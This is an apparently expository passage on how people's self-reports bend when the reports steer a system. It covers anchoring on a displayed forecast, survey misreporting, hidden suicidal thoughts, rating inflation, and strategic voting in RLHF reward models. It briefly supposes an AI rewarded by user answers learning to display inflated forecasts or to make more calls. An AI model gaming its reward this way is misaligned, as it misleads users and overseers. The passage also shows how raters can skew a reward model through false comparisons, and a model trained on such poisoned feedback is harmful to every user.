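People's own previous ratings can influence their next one, even when no score is displayed. *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (2012) examined ratings on MovieLens and a similar site, WikiLens, and found that people tend to give a high rating after a high one and a low rating after a low one. The effect weakened as the number of ratings in between grew. The previous rating probably served as a starting point for the next, although a person's mood could also have affected several ratings in a row. A wish to be consistent is a less likely explanation, because the ratings were of different things and it isn't inconsistent to like one film more than another.

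A user will try to be consistent only if she remembers her earlier answer and cares about it. If she told the assistant on Monday that her new job was going well, a low score on Tuesday might feel like admitting she had been wrong. This is more likely if the app shows last week's answers above tonight's question. Survey organisations that interview people repeatedly face the same problem. Some remind people of their previous answers, which removes spurious changes but can also hide real ones.

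A company could separate consistency from anchoring by showing some users their own last rating and others an equal rating from a stranger. Both groups see the same number, so if the first group's new ratings are closer to it, anchoring alone doesn't explain the difference.

Users may also try to give the answer the company seems to want. Psychologists call the cues that reveal a hoped-for answer demand characteristics. If the assistant writes "I cleared your reminders so that you could have a calmer evening. How was it?", a polite user will find it awkward to say that the evening was dreadful. Unlike a user who deliberately exaggerates to influence the system, she doesn't expect to gain anything from giving a higher score. The company can leave out the hint and ask only how the evening was. It can measure the hint's effect by randomly assigning users to one wording or the other.

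Other users' opinions can have a similar influence. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of research on recommenders, calls people's tendency to behave like the majority "conformity bias". It points out that this bias can reinforce itself, because following the majority makes the data more lopsided and gives later users a stronger majority to follow. An assistant that displayed the average mood of "people like you" could start the same cycle in mood reports.

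### What raters expect of the machine

People's beliefs about how capable an AI system is also influence how they rate its behaviour. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed participants 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator and asked which clip in each pair they preferred. They told participants that the answers would be used to improve a self-driving car, not to grade the clips. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, but in one the car drove cautiously and in the other it drove faster, in a way that would be dangerous if it made a mistake.

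Before rating the clips, one group watched a video in which the car drove well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. People who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The difference was small to moderate. Ignoring ties, a random person from the crash group would have a stronger preference for the cautious clips than a random person from the good-driving group about 65% of the time.

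Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The researchers also dropped 113 of the 259 participants in quality checks, and analysed only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The experiment is decent evidence that beliefs about a system affect ratings, but it is a poor basis for estimating how large the effect would be among professional raters.

This shift also isn't obviously a mistake. If a car can't steer precisely, a rater who knows this should prefer the road that stays away from the cliff. Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea with simulated raters and a simple agent that moved around a grid with two deadly squares. Accurate beliefs about the agent's control usually led to better scores, but not always. When the agent's choices were randomly overridden half the time, preferences that allowed for this led to an average score of −7.36, compared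 with −8.45 for preferences that assumed perfect control. When the choices were overridden only a tenth of the time, assuming perfect control led to the better score (3.11 against 1.47).

The researchers suggest telling raters about a system's known limits and showing them its latest behaviour as training goes on. This makes sense when people are judging what a machine should do, but not for the evening question, because how good the user's day was doesn't depend on her opinion of the assistant. If a video of the assistant's successes raised her ratings, the company would learn nothing about her days from the increase.

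### A forecast that partly confirms itself

Let $s$ be how good the user's day really was, $p$ the forecast she sees, and $w$ the weight she gives it. Her answer is

$$a = (1-w)\,s + w\,p$$

If her true state is 5, the displayed forecast is 7 and $w = 0.2$, she answers $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 7 = 5.4$. The television experiments found a weight of about 0.2. The forecast was wrong by 2 points, but when the company checks it against her answer, the error appears to be only 1.6, because seeing the forecast moved her answer toward it.

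Now suppose that the software learns from her answer and displays a new forecast the next evening. A simple rule is to move the forecast a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward the latest answer:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(a_t - p_t)$$

Substituting her answer and subtracting $s$ from both sides gives

$$p_{t+1} - s = \left[1 - \eta(1-w)\right](p_t - s)$$

With $\eta = 0.25$, the bracket is 0.8, so the error shrinks by a fifth each evening. If all her days are 5s, the forecast goes from 7 to 6.6, then 6.28, and reaches about 5.2 after ten evenings. If the company had hidden the forecast, the error would have shrunk by a quarter each evening and the forecast would have reached about 5.1. Anchoring slows the correction, but the forecast still settles at 5 unless the user repeats whatever she sees ($w = 1$), in which case her reports would match any forecast and it would never change.

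Anchoring also makes her good and bad days look more alike. If the forecast stays at 6, she rates a day of 4 as 4.4 and a day of 8 as 7.6. An action that improved her day by 1 point would seem to improve it by 0.8.

The loop settles in the wrong place if the company adds some optimism. Suppose the software estimates her typical day from her answers, but displays a number $b$ points higher to encourage her. Her answers and the software's estimate then settle at

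$$s + \frac{w\,b}{1-w}$$

With $b = 2$ and $w = 0.2$, this is 5.5. The assistant displays 7.5 every evening and she answers 5.5, although her days are still 5s. If the software could choose $b$ and its reward was her answer, it would learn to display the highest number she would still believe.

The result also changes if the forecast has a lasting effect on how she feels. Suppose she reports her state exactly, but each day her state moves 5% of the way toward the forecast, while the forecast still moves 25% of the way toward her answer. Starting from a state of 5 and a forecast of 7, both settle at about 5.33. The mistaken first forecast has raised her state by about 0.33, and once the two match, her answers can't reveal the mistake. A forecast that started too low would lower her state in the same way. The 5% is invented, and the sleep experiments don't show whether a displayed score has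 any lasting effect on mood.

### Asking first, hiding the score and randomising

The simplest safeguard is for the assistant to display its forecast only after the user has entered her rating. The press release on the MovieLens experiments similarly recommends interfaces that let people concentrate on rating while ignoring predictions. Asking first prevents her from anchoring on tonight's forecast, but she may still remember last night's. It also doesn't prevent anchoring on scores from other sources. Takeuchi, Suwa and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Objective Push-Type Sleep Feedback on Habitual Sleep Behavior*, note that personalised sleep feedback is the most common function of sleep trackers. Many users may therefore have seen a score on their watch hours before the assistant asks.

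Hiding the forecast altogether removes more of the problem, including any effect it has on her mood. But she then loses any benefit she might get from seeing it, and she can't see what the software has concluded about her or tell it that it's wrong. This matters most when the assistant acts on the forecast. If it cancels her reminders because it expects a bad day, she has good reason to want to know why. A reasonable compromise is to keep the forecasts, and an explanation of how the software uses them, on a separate page that opens after she has answered.

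The company could measure the pull for its own question and users by showing the forecast to a random half of them. If the average day is a 5, the average forecast is 7 and $w$ is 0.2, the users who see the forecast will give an average rating of 5.4, and the rest will average 5.0. When ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the company needs about 400 users in each half for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It could learn more by varying the displayed number, as Adomavicius and colleagues did, but then it would be showing people forecasts that it knows to be false.

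The comparison measures how much the displayed forecast changes people's answers, but not whether it also changes how they feel. Asking again the next morning, in words instead of numbers, would help separate the two, since having seen a 7 on the screen is less likely to affect whether someone says that she slept badly and argued with her sister.

Some researchers have tried to correct ratings afterwards. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* considers an algorithm that adjusts ratings known to be biased. In the example above, the company could solve for her true state:

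$$s = \frac{a - w\,p}{1-w}$$

This correction turns the 5.4 back into a 5. But it would wrongly lower a 5 to 4.5 for a user who ignored the forecast, and the joke experiment found that people differ widely in how much they follow a prediction. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Sinha, Gleich and Ramani, 2017) tackles the related problem of working out which ratings a person gave because the site had recommended the item. Its method needs only one snapshot of the ratings, but it relies on assumptions about how recommendations influence people. If a company never shows the forecast to a small random group of users, their ratings need no such correction, and the company can use them to check any correction it applies to other users.

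## How answers change when they have consequences for the respondent

A user whose ratings drift toward a displayed forecast gains nothing from the drift. But if the evening assistant asks three more questions after every score below 5, or calls her emergency contact after a 1, she has a practical reason to enter a different number, no matter how well she knows what her day was like.

Researchers have found that people in surveys, health studies and online markets change their answers to avoid unwanted consequences. These ranged from a minute of extra questions to harming somebody else's income.

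### Saying no to avoid more questions

Surveys often use filter questions, which determine whether a person gets further questions. "Did you buy a coat in the past three months?" is a filter if a yes leads to questions about the price and the shop. In the interleafed format, the interviewer asks these follow-ups straight after each yes and then moves on to the next item, such as shoes. In the grouped format, the interviewer asks all the filter questions before any follow-ups, so people have answered every filter by the time they find out that a yes leads to more questions.

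People usually say yes more often in the grouped format. One explanation is motivated misreporting, which means giving a false answer to avoid extra questions or other burdens. After a few items in the interleafed format, people notice that answering no is quicker. Another possible explanation is acquiescence, the tendency of some people to say yes to any yes/no question, which a long run of such questions might encourage. In that case, the extra yeses would be false and the grouped format would be less accurate.

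Researchers need to know the true answers to tell which explanation is right. In *Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys*, Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) ran a telephone survey and linked the answers to administrative records. They found strong support for motivated misreporting and less for acquiescence. In their account, people in the interleafed format learn that the filters trigger more questions and begin to say no. They call their results the first clear evidence that the grouped format is more accurate, but they also found that the under-reporting doesn't always occur.

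When people answer a question every day, it matters whether they misreport more with practice. In *Motivated misreporting in web panels*, Bach and Eckman (2018) asked members of an online panel filter questions in two consecutive months. The researchers randomly assigned members to one of three question formats and reassigned them at random in the second month, according to the archived record of the data (Eckman and Kreuter, *Motivated Underreporting*, 2013). Misreporting varied with the format, as usual, but did not get worse between the two months.

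*Panel Conditioning in the U.S. Consumer Expenditure Survey* (Eckman and Bach, 2021) is a much larger analysis, covering 10,416 people who had answered four waves of the survey. Each purchase a household reports in this survey leads to questions about the amount spent and other details. The results were also reassuring, since the quality of people's answers did not fall over time and tended to rise.

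These people weren't necessarily honest. Eckman's *Motivated Misreporting*, an online overview of this research, estimates that respondents under-reported purchases by about 5 percentage points in the first wave of the same survey. People can learn within a single interview that answering yes brings more questions, so under-reporting may begin in the first wave and stay at much the same level. People who complete four waves are probably also more conscientious than those who drop out, although the result held for a larger group with two waves.

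Misreporting also does not always increase with the effort of answering. In an experiment Eckman describes, smartphone users triggered as many follow-up questions as other people, despite small screens and slow loading. But their answers to those questions were worse, especially in the grouped format. Grouping may therefore produce more honest yeses but poorer follow-up answers.

A constant bias barely affects comparisons over time, but a change in the questionnaire can look like a change in people's lives. If in March the company starts asking "What went wrong?" after low scores, some users will give higher scores to avoid the question. The software would attribute the rise to whatever else it changed that month. The company can prevent this by asking the same number of questions after every score. The designers of the opioid programme PowerED did something similar when they gave other questions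 to patients who denied taking pills.

### Hiding suicidal thoughts to avoid a phone call

People have a stronger reason to misreport when an answer can lead to an unwanted phone call than when it only leads to a few extra questions. Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, recruited American adults who had thought about killing themselves in the previous six months. Three times a day for 30 days, participants rated statements about death and suicide from 1 to 5. If they gave any of these a 2 or more, the app reminded them of crisis services. If they gave a 3 or more to a statement about wanting to die or taking their life, a trained member of the research team tried to phone them within 12 hours to assess the danger.

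Afterwards, 94 participants completed a survey about the experience. The researchers asked those who remembered having suicidal thoughts while filling in a form whether they had ever concealed the thoughts or given a number that was too low. Of the 81 people who answered, 59% said they had done at least one of these things, and 32% said they had done so repeatedly.

Of those who had considered hiding their thoughts, 70% to 80% said they didn't want the researchers to contact them, which was the most common reason. At least half feared that the emergency services would come to check on them, and about a third feared that a hospital would hold them against their will. A few felt guilty or embarrassed, or believed they were in no danger.

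The researchers had tried to allay these fears by explaining in advance that they would not send the emergency services on the basis of survey answers alone, but evidently the explanation wasn't enough. They never sent the emergency services during the study.

The 59% is a share of people rather than of answers, so it doesn't show how inaccurate the data were overall. Some participants may also have been unwilling to admit afterwards that they had hidden something. Knorr and Ammerman mention an earlier study in which 22% of participants under-reported their intent to kill themselves, so the rate probably varies with the people, the question and the threshold for a call.

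Dropping the calls would remove the main reason for concealment. *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* (Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a German study without such calls, whose participants had just left psychiatric hospitals after a suicide attempt or crisis. The researchers told them that nobody would monitor their answers and gave them emergency numbers. These participants had less to fear from an honest answer, although the study didn't test whether they were more honest. But without monitoring, nobody could step in when a participant reported an intention to die.

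The main argument for keeping the calls is that a high answer may be the only warning anyone gets. In the American study, the researchers completed 78 calls with 33 participants, 18 of whom made or reviewed a safety plan. When the researchers later asked what would have made honest answers easier, three of the 43 participants who gave a usable reply said that knowing the team would check in had made them more comfortable. But 23 said they would be fully comfortable only without some of the safety procedures, such as compulsory calls or visits from the emergency services.

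Experts also favour contacting participants, at least those at high risk. Nock, Kleiman and colleagues (2020), in *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, surveyed a panel of scientists, clinicians, lawyers, ethicists and people with experience of suicidal thoughts. Of those who answered, 94% thought researchers should contact a high-risk participant directly. They split evenly on whether to ask the emergency services to visit, and most thought an automated message was enough for people at low or moderate risk.

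One possible compromise is to raise the threshold for phoning participants. Knorr and Ammerman set it at 3 out of 5, which they consider cautious. With a higher threshold, fewer people would have a reason to hide their thoughts, and the researchers could concentrate on those in most danger, but they would miss anyone in serious danger who answered 3. Participants could also learn to stay under the new threshold, so researchers should check whether answers cluster just below it.

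Concealment can also make an intervention seem to work. After people reported more suicidal thinking than usual, their next score on a scale from 4 to 20 averaged 4.95 if they had completed a call in between and 5.22 if they had not. The calls may have helped a little, or people may have learned from them to enter lower numbers. In either case, a system rewarded for lowering the score would learn to make more calls.

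### Poor health as a reason for not working

People may also report a problem because they benefit from reporting it. On average, people without jobs report worse health than people with jobs. Much of the difference is real, because illness causes some people to lose their jobs and losing a job can make people ill. But people may also exaggerate their poor health because it is a respectable reason for not working or because it can entitle them to a disability pension. Economists call this justification bias.

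People may exaggerate in a survey even though the interviewer can't grant or stop a pension. Some may doubt that their answers are confidential, or want to repeat what they told the pension office. Others may want to explain themselves to the interviewer. Promising people that their answers have no consequences removes the financial motive only if they believe the promise, and it doesn't remove the wish to look respectable.

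To separate exaggeration from illness, researchers compare people in and out of work whose health is similar on a measure they can't easily adjust, such as medical records or grip strength. Suppose workers rate their health 7 out of 10 on average and people out of work rate theirs 5. If the gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.8 among people with similar medical records, at least part of the original gap was real illness. The remaining 0.8 may be exaggeration, but it may also be illness that the records miss. Back pain and depression are common reasons for claiming a disability pension, and doctors often can't tell much about their severity from an examination. Medical records can also overstate illness among people claiming a pension, because someone who needs a doctor's note for a claim has more reason to see a doctor.

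Researchers can also follow the same people as they leave work or return to it. This rules out the possibility that people out of work were always gloomier about their health. But people often leave work because their health has changed, so researchers can't tell from the timing alone whether the answers changed because of illness or because of a motive to report poor health.

A change in pension rules is a better test, because it changes the incentive to report a disability without directly changing anyone's health. Suppose a government makes disability pensions easier to get for people over 55. If reported disability then rises in that age group but not among 54-year-olds, and hospital admissions stay the same in both groups, worse health is unlikely to explain the rise.

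Vignettes that correct for differences in how people use a scale are less useful when answers have consequences for the respondent. A man who exaggerates his own back pain has no reason to exaggerate the pain of a stranger in a vignette, so he rates the vignettes honestly and the correction leaves his exaggeration in place.

Economists disagree about how much people out of work over-report illness. Some comparisons with medical records suggest that they do, while other research has found that people's own accounts of whether they can work agree, on average, with officials' decisions about their benefit claims. A system that gave less weight to health reports from everyone out of work would therefore probably deny help to many people who are ill.

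### Sparing a freelancer a bad rating

People also adjust their answers to protect others. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large website where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and data entry. When a job ends, the employer rates the freelancer from 1 to 5 stars, and future employers can see the rating. The share of jobs that got a perfect 5 rose from 33% at the start of 2007 to 85% by May 2016.

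The freelancers might have improved, but employers also judged them more favourably in public than in private. For several months, the freelancing site also privately asked employers whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised not to share the answer with freelancers or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave 3 stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% publicly gave the freelancer more than 4 stars. Hardly any employers praised a freelancer in private and criticised them in public.

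From June 2014, the private question used a scale from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, the average private score fell while the average public score for the same jobs rose slightly. Employers were apparently becoming less satisfied but giving more generous public ratings.

Written comments provide evidence over a longer period. Filippas and colleagues trained a program on early comments to predict star ratings from the words. The average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 over about a decade, but the comments from early 2016 predicted an average of only 4.25. This suggests about two thirds of the rise was inflation, with employers giving more stars for the same satisfaction. The figure was 57% when the researchers trained the program on later comments. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

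The comments may also have become more flattering. If so, inflation accounts for even more of the rise. For example, one employer called a job the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development.

In March 2015, the site started to publish each freelancer's average private score. It updated the average only after five new scores, so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which. The private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. The rise relative to the comments was small, at 0.13 points in the simplest estimate, but it seems to have grown over the following months.

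Fear of revenge can't easily explain this, because the scores were still anonymous. The researchers conclude that employers didn't want to damage a freelancer's prospects. They acknowledge another possible explanation, that freelancers told employers how much the scores now mattered. The site also made the change for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group. In the abstract of the published version, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) say only that they consider the likely causes.

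### How inflation changes what a rating means

The 2020 version of the paper includes a simple model of an employer who has just received bad work. Honesty gives the employer a benefit $b$, such as the satisfaction of warning others. A bad rating reduces the freelancer's next wage by $\Delta w$, and the employer feels a share $c$ of that loss as guilt or trouble. The employer therefore gives an honest bad rating only if $b > c\,\Delta w$. The wage loss depends on how honest other employers are:

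$$\Delta w = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(q_H - q_L)^2}{k - p\,k^2}$$

Here $\theta$ is the share of skilled freelancers, $q_H$ and $q_L$ are the chances that skilled and unskilled freelancers do good work, $k$ is the chance that a randomly chosen freelancer does bad work, and $p$ is the share of employers who rate bad work honestly.

Suppose that half of the freelancers are skilled and do good work 80% of the time, and the rest do good work 20% of the time. If every employer rates honestly, a freelancer with a good rating has a 68% chance of doing good work on the next job, and one with a bad rating has a 32% chance. If good work is worth $100, the next employer will pay the first freelancer $68 and the second $32. If no employer admits to receiving bad work, everyone has a good rating, so ratings no longer help predict who will do good work, and the next employer pays everyone the average of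 $50.

In this version of the model, inflation slows as it spreads. The cost of a bad rating falls from $36 when everyone is honest to $18 when almost nobody is, so employers have less reason to feel guilty about giving one. But in another version that Filippas and colleagues consider, employers always report disastrous work and only sometimes report mediocre work. As fewer mediocre jobs get bad ratings, a bad rating becomes a stronger sign of disaster, so the next employer offers less. This version is closer to what happened to Uber and Lyft drivers, for whom anything below 5 stars now counts as bad.

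Once most ratings reach the top of the scale, they can rise no further, which statisticians call a ceiling effect. Employers who are pleased and employers who are delighted both give a 5, and no later correction can separate them. One can measure the loss by asking how much it tells you to learn whether a rating was perfect. If a share $s$ of ratings are perfect, the average information in bits is

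$$H = -s\log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

Learning whether a rating is perfect gives 0.91 bits of information when 33% of ratings are perfect, but 0.61 bits when 85% are. A fair coin toss gives one bit. The drop doesn't prove that the ratings became less useful, because small differences near the top might still separate good freelancers from average ones.

The researchers therefore also measured how much of the variation in ratings depended on which freelancer did the job. The share not explained by the choice of freelancer rose from 0.32 to 0.70 between 2007 and 2016, which suggests that the ratings became much noisier. But this interpretation depends on freelancers' abilities varying as much in 2016 as in 2007. If the worst freelancers had left the site, the unexplained share would have risen even without inflation.

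Average ratings also rose on four other websites, including ones for renting homes and hiring freelancers. Product ratings are less prone to inflation, and some earlier research found that they fell over time. This fits the explanation based on guilt, since people are less likely to feel guilty about giving a bad rating to a product than to a person.

A company might train a customer-service chatbot on customers' ratings of its human staff. If customers know that a low score could cost an employee a bonus, many will give a poor conversation the top score. A chatbot trained on these ratings would learn to reproduce poor conversations along with good ones.

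### National happiness as a target

Governments could also use people's reports to guide policy. In *A happy choice*, Frijters, Clark and colleagues (2020) argue that well-being should be the goal of government. They stress citizens' political agency, and therefore the importance of people's own evaluations of their lives.

The economist Bruno Frey and several co-authors have warned against making national happiness a target. They predict that governments would manipulate the figures to look successful, and that citizens would misreport their happiness to get the policies they want.

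Citizens would have little to gain by understating their happiness in a large survey. If one of 10,000 respondents answers 0 instead of 7, the average falls by 0.0007 points. The incentive is stronger if a government gives extra money to unhappy towns and interviews 50 people in each. If ten of those 50 agreed to answer 3 instead of 7, they would lower their town's average by 0.8 points. Someone might also give a low score as a protest, without calculating whether it will change anything.

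Officials would find it easier to influence the figures. They could move the survey from a dark month to a sunny one, or stop asking about politics just before the question about happiness, without anyone giving a false answer. An independent statistical office with fixed questions and dates would make this harder.

Goodhart's law can also apply when everyone is honest. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2019) want governments to collect well-being measures routinely but don't think these measures can yet compete with economic ones (*Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators*, a reply to Frijters and his colleagues). Kimball, one of the co-authors, later posted online a passage they had written on Goodhart's law that was left out of the final version (*National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*).

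One argument is that a happiness question gives some parts of life too little weight. In one study, people were more likely to choose an option with a higher income than to think it would make them happier or more satisfied. Apparently they wanted things from money that their happiness scores would not reflect. A government that maximised life satisfaction on a limited budget would choose whatever raised the score most cheaply. If the score gave too little weight to the future or to people abroad, the government might spend too little on education or foreign aid. Life satisfaction would then become a worse guide to what people want, even if everyone answered honestly.

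So far this is mostly prediction. The researchers observed a mismatch between people's choices and their expected happiness, but the passage gives no example of a government that went wrong by pursuing life satisfaction. Frey's warning also rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. Employers did inflate their ratings once these had consequences, which makes the warning more plausible, but a single rating matters far more to a freelancer than a single survey answer does to a government.

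Kimball and his co-authors argue that a government can be sure that targeting the score on a single question won't backfire only if that score can never rise while overall well-being falls. This is a very high standard. National income doesn't meet it either, because it can rise when people work themselves sick. A more useful question is whether a government would do better with happiness scores than without them.

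Political agency is a good reason to let people judge their own lives, but it doesn't settle how to use their answers. Someone can sincerely give her life a 7 and still object when the government cuts her daughter's school budget to raise the score. Benjamin and colleagues favour an index that combines several questions, which could give neglected parts of life their proper weight. This would reduce the distortion that arises even when everyone is honest, but people could still answer each question dishonestly.

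### Separating the answer from its consequence

People have less reason to misreport an answer that has no consequences for them. Researchers who only want to describe people can often remove the consequences by keeping answers confidential and asking everyone the same number of questions. The private ratings on the freelancing site were more candid than the public ones, but they began to inflate too once the site published them, even anonymously.

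Self-reports that are used to steer a system always have some consequences. In the VA pain trial, patients' reports would have saved no therapist time if the software had ignored them. The evening assistant can't adapt to a user's ratings without letting them affect what it does.

A company can still remove the consequences from a small share of answers. Suppose that on one evening in ten, chosen at random, the assistant tells the user that tonight's score is for research only and won't change its behaviour. If her scores average 5.6 on those evenings and 5.0 on the others, she is probably lowering her scores on the other evenings to influence the assistant's behaviour. The company has to keep its promise, because she will stop believing it if the assistant seems to react anyway. The test would miss a user who gives false scores every evening out of habit.

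The company can also let users ask for what they want. If the screen had a button for a quiet day, the user who gives 4s to get her reminders cleared would no longer need to. The company would learn that she wants fewer reminders, and her score could go back to describing her day. A button works well when the company doesn't mind who presses it. It works less well for therapist time, since more patients may ask than the therapists can see.

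It also can't replace a safety call, because the people who most need a call may be the least likely to want one. Researchers can at least make the call less unwelcome. In the American study, they phoned participants unless asked to text instead, and Knorr and Ammerman now suggest offering everyone the choice.

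## How people answer strategically to steer a shared system

The user who gives false 4s to get her reminders cleared changes the assistant only for herself. But many systems learn from more than one person's answers. A family might share one assistant, or a company might use ratings from a few hundred people to set an assistant's tone for a million users. Anyone who wants to change such a system has to consider how it will combine her answer with other people's, and an honest answer may not be the most effective one.

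### When believing that answers matter encourages honesty

Economists met this problem in surveys that ask what people would pay for cleaner water or a new product. Some dismissed the answers as meaningless because the questions were hypothetical, and others because respondents would try to influence the result. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, instead asked how a self-interested person would answer different kinds of question. Their theory covers "consequential" questions, where the respondent believes her answer might affect a decision and cares about the outcome.

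If she doesn't believe this or doesn't care, every answer has the same effect on her. Researchers often assume that people with nothing at stake tell the truth. In a 2000 draft included in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference*, Carson, Groves and Mark Machina accept that this may be true but argue that economic theory gives no reason to expect it. This complicates the suggestion that the evening assistant should sometimes tell users that tonight's score is for research only. That promise removes a user's reason to lie, but it may also remove her reason to think about the answer, so the company should check whether people answer faster or more uniformly on those evenings.

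When a question is consequential, the best answer depends on the type of question. Suppose a city asks residents to vote yes or no on a park that would add $30 to everyone's taxes. If a resident values the park at $v$ dollars and her yes raises the chance of building it by $p$, voting yes gains her $p(v-30)$ on average. For any $p$ above zero, this is positive only if the park is worth more than $30 to her, so she should answer honestly. This holds only if she believes the offer is final. If she expects a no to bring a cheaper offer, she might vote against a park she would happily pay $30 for.

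Suppose a company asks someone whether she would buy a new $30 gadget. Even if she is only mildly curious, she loses nothing by saying yes, because a yes makes the company more likely to produce it and she can decide later whether to buy. The same applies when a charity asks whether people would donate to a project. Carson and Groves (2011) argue in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions* that real surveys fit this pattern. Polls shortly before referendums predict the votes well on average, while surveys overestimate donations and tend to overestimate sales of new products. A wish to look generous could also explain why surveys overestimate donations, but it is a less natural explanation for the sales.

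*Consequentiality* (Carson, Groves and List, 2014) tested the theory in a field experiment where people voted on whether to provide a public good. The results were consistent with the theory's predictions, but two of the three researchers had developed the theory.

People's beliefs about whether their answers matter are hard to study just by asking. Whitehead and Cockerill randomly varied the tax in a survey about water conservation in North Carolina, and found that people's belief in the survey's influence was linked to how they voted. People who favour a proposal might, for instance, persuade themselves that their votes count. A company that wants to know how such beliefs affect ratings should randomly vary what it tells users about their ratings' influence, instead of comparing users who already believe their ratings matter with those who don't.

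Some odd answers aren't strategic. The Environmental Law Institute draft points out that people given an implausible price often answer as if it were the price they expect. Similarly, if a user is asked whether she would like an assistant that always predicts her headaches, she may answer about the unreliable one she imagines.

For the evening assistant, the theory favours a simple vote between two options, such as whether to keep or drop a morning message for everyone. Adding even one more option can give people a reason not to vote for their first choice. Suppose a user most wants a shorter message, would accept the current one and would hate a longer one. If she thinks the shorter message has little support, she may vote for the current one to keep the longer one from winning. A rating from 0 to 10 gives her many more ways to misstate what she wants.

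### Three people and one setting

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carla share an assistant, and each enters how talkative it should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Ann wants 3, Bob wants 4 and Carla wants 8, and each is happier the closer the setting is to their own number. If everyone answers honestly and the software averages their entries, the setting is 5.

Carla can do better by entering 10, which raises the average to 5.67. Bob now finds the assistant too talkative, so he enters 0, which lowers the average to 4.33. Ann still wants less talk, so she also enters 0, and the average falls to 3.33. That is too quiet for Bob, who raises his entry to 2. The entries are now 0, 2 and 10, which average 4, and nobody can get a better result by changing their own entry.

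Carla exaggerated first and ended up worse off, with a setting of 4 instead of 5. She can't fix this by going back to an honest 8, because the average would drop to 3.33. The entries also no longer describe what people want, and anyone who looked at them would think Ann wanted silence.

If the software uses the median (the middle entry), the honest answers give 4. Carla can enter 10 instead of 8, but the median is still 4, and if she enters less than 4 she moves the setting further from what she wants. Ann is in the same position on the other side, and Bob already has his ideal setting. Whatever the others enter, none of the three can gain by lying. A rule with this property is called strategyproof. Hao and Duan (2026) note in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that the result goes back to the economist Hervé Moulin, and that the median even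 withstands groups who coordinate their answers.

Once everyone exaggerated, the average also ended up at 4, but only by coincidence. If the three had wanted 1, 2 and 8, Ann and Bob would both have entered 0 and Carla 10. The average would have been 3.33, while the median of their honest answers would have been 2.

The median's main weakness is that it doesn't reflect how much people care. Carla may be blind and depend on spoken messages, while Ann and Bob find them mildly annoying, but the median stays at 4 whether she enters 5 or 10. The guarantee also requires each person to have one ideal setting and to like other settings less the further they are from it. It can fail if someone likes a silent assistant or a very talkative one but dislikes anything in between.

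A company could also use medians to compare daily ratings under two versions of the assistant. A user who dislikes a new behaviour would then gain little by answering 0 instead of 3. But the new behaviour could make a fifth of users miserable without changing the median, so the company would still have to look at the low scores.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Chatbot developers usually fit a reward model to people's comparisons rather than asking people for a number and averaging it. This amounts to holding an election. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of systems that learn how to combine people's preferences, reports that researchers have shown that common training methods act as voting rules, most notably the Borda count, even when developers don't intend to choose a voting rule.

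In a Borda count, each voter ranks the options, and an option gets one point for every option ranked below it. If raters compare every pair of replies equally often, a standard reward model that fits the comparisons as well as possible orders the replies as a Borda count would. The number of wins it predicts for each reply equals the reply's actual number of wins. A reply with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, so ordering replies by score is the same as ordering them by wins, and those wins are the Borda points. The match is looser in practice because real comparisons cover only a small share of possible pairs, and the reward model must estimate the rest from the text.

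A Borda count rewards people for lying about options they don't care about. Suppose five raters judge replies A, B and C. Three prefer them in the order A, B, C, and the other two in the order B, A, C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the three raters | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Honest points from the other two | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Honest total | **8** | 7 | 0 |
| Points if the two claim to prefer C to A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
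| Total after the lie | 6 | **7** | 2 |

The two raters get their favourite, B, by claiming that C, the worst reply, is better than A. The developers can't detect this from the comparisons, because two people who really preferred C to A would have given the same answers. The reward model ranks B highest, but it also learns from the false comparisons that C has some merit.

Raters benefit from lying only if they care which reply wins, for example because they use the chatbot themselves or want it to favour a political view or a product. Security researchers have found that a single user's votes can change how a model behaves for everyone.

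### One labeller against the rest

Some newer training methods estimate what each person wants separately and then combine the estimates. This might protect people with unusual tastes, but Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it can also give each of those people a lot of power to manipulate the result.

In one model, $k$ people, called labellers, each compare $n$ pairs of replies. Every reply has a list of measurable features, $\phi$, such as length and warmth. Labeller $i$ has a list of weights, $\theta_i$, for how much she values each feature, and a reply is worth the weighted sum $\theta_i \cdot \phi$ to her. The system should choose the replies with the highest average value across labellers. A labeller can lie by answering as if she had different weights.

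In one of their examples, with names and features added here, Dana cares only about brevity and Eli only about warmth. Reply A scores 0.5 on both features, so it is worth 0.5 to each labeller, or 1 in total. Reply B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth, so it is worth 0.75 to Dana and nothing to Eli. If both labellers answer honestly, the system chooses A because its total is higher.

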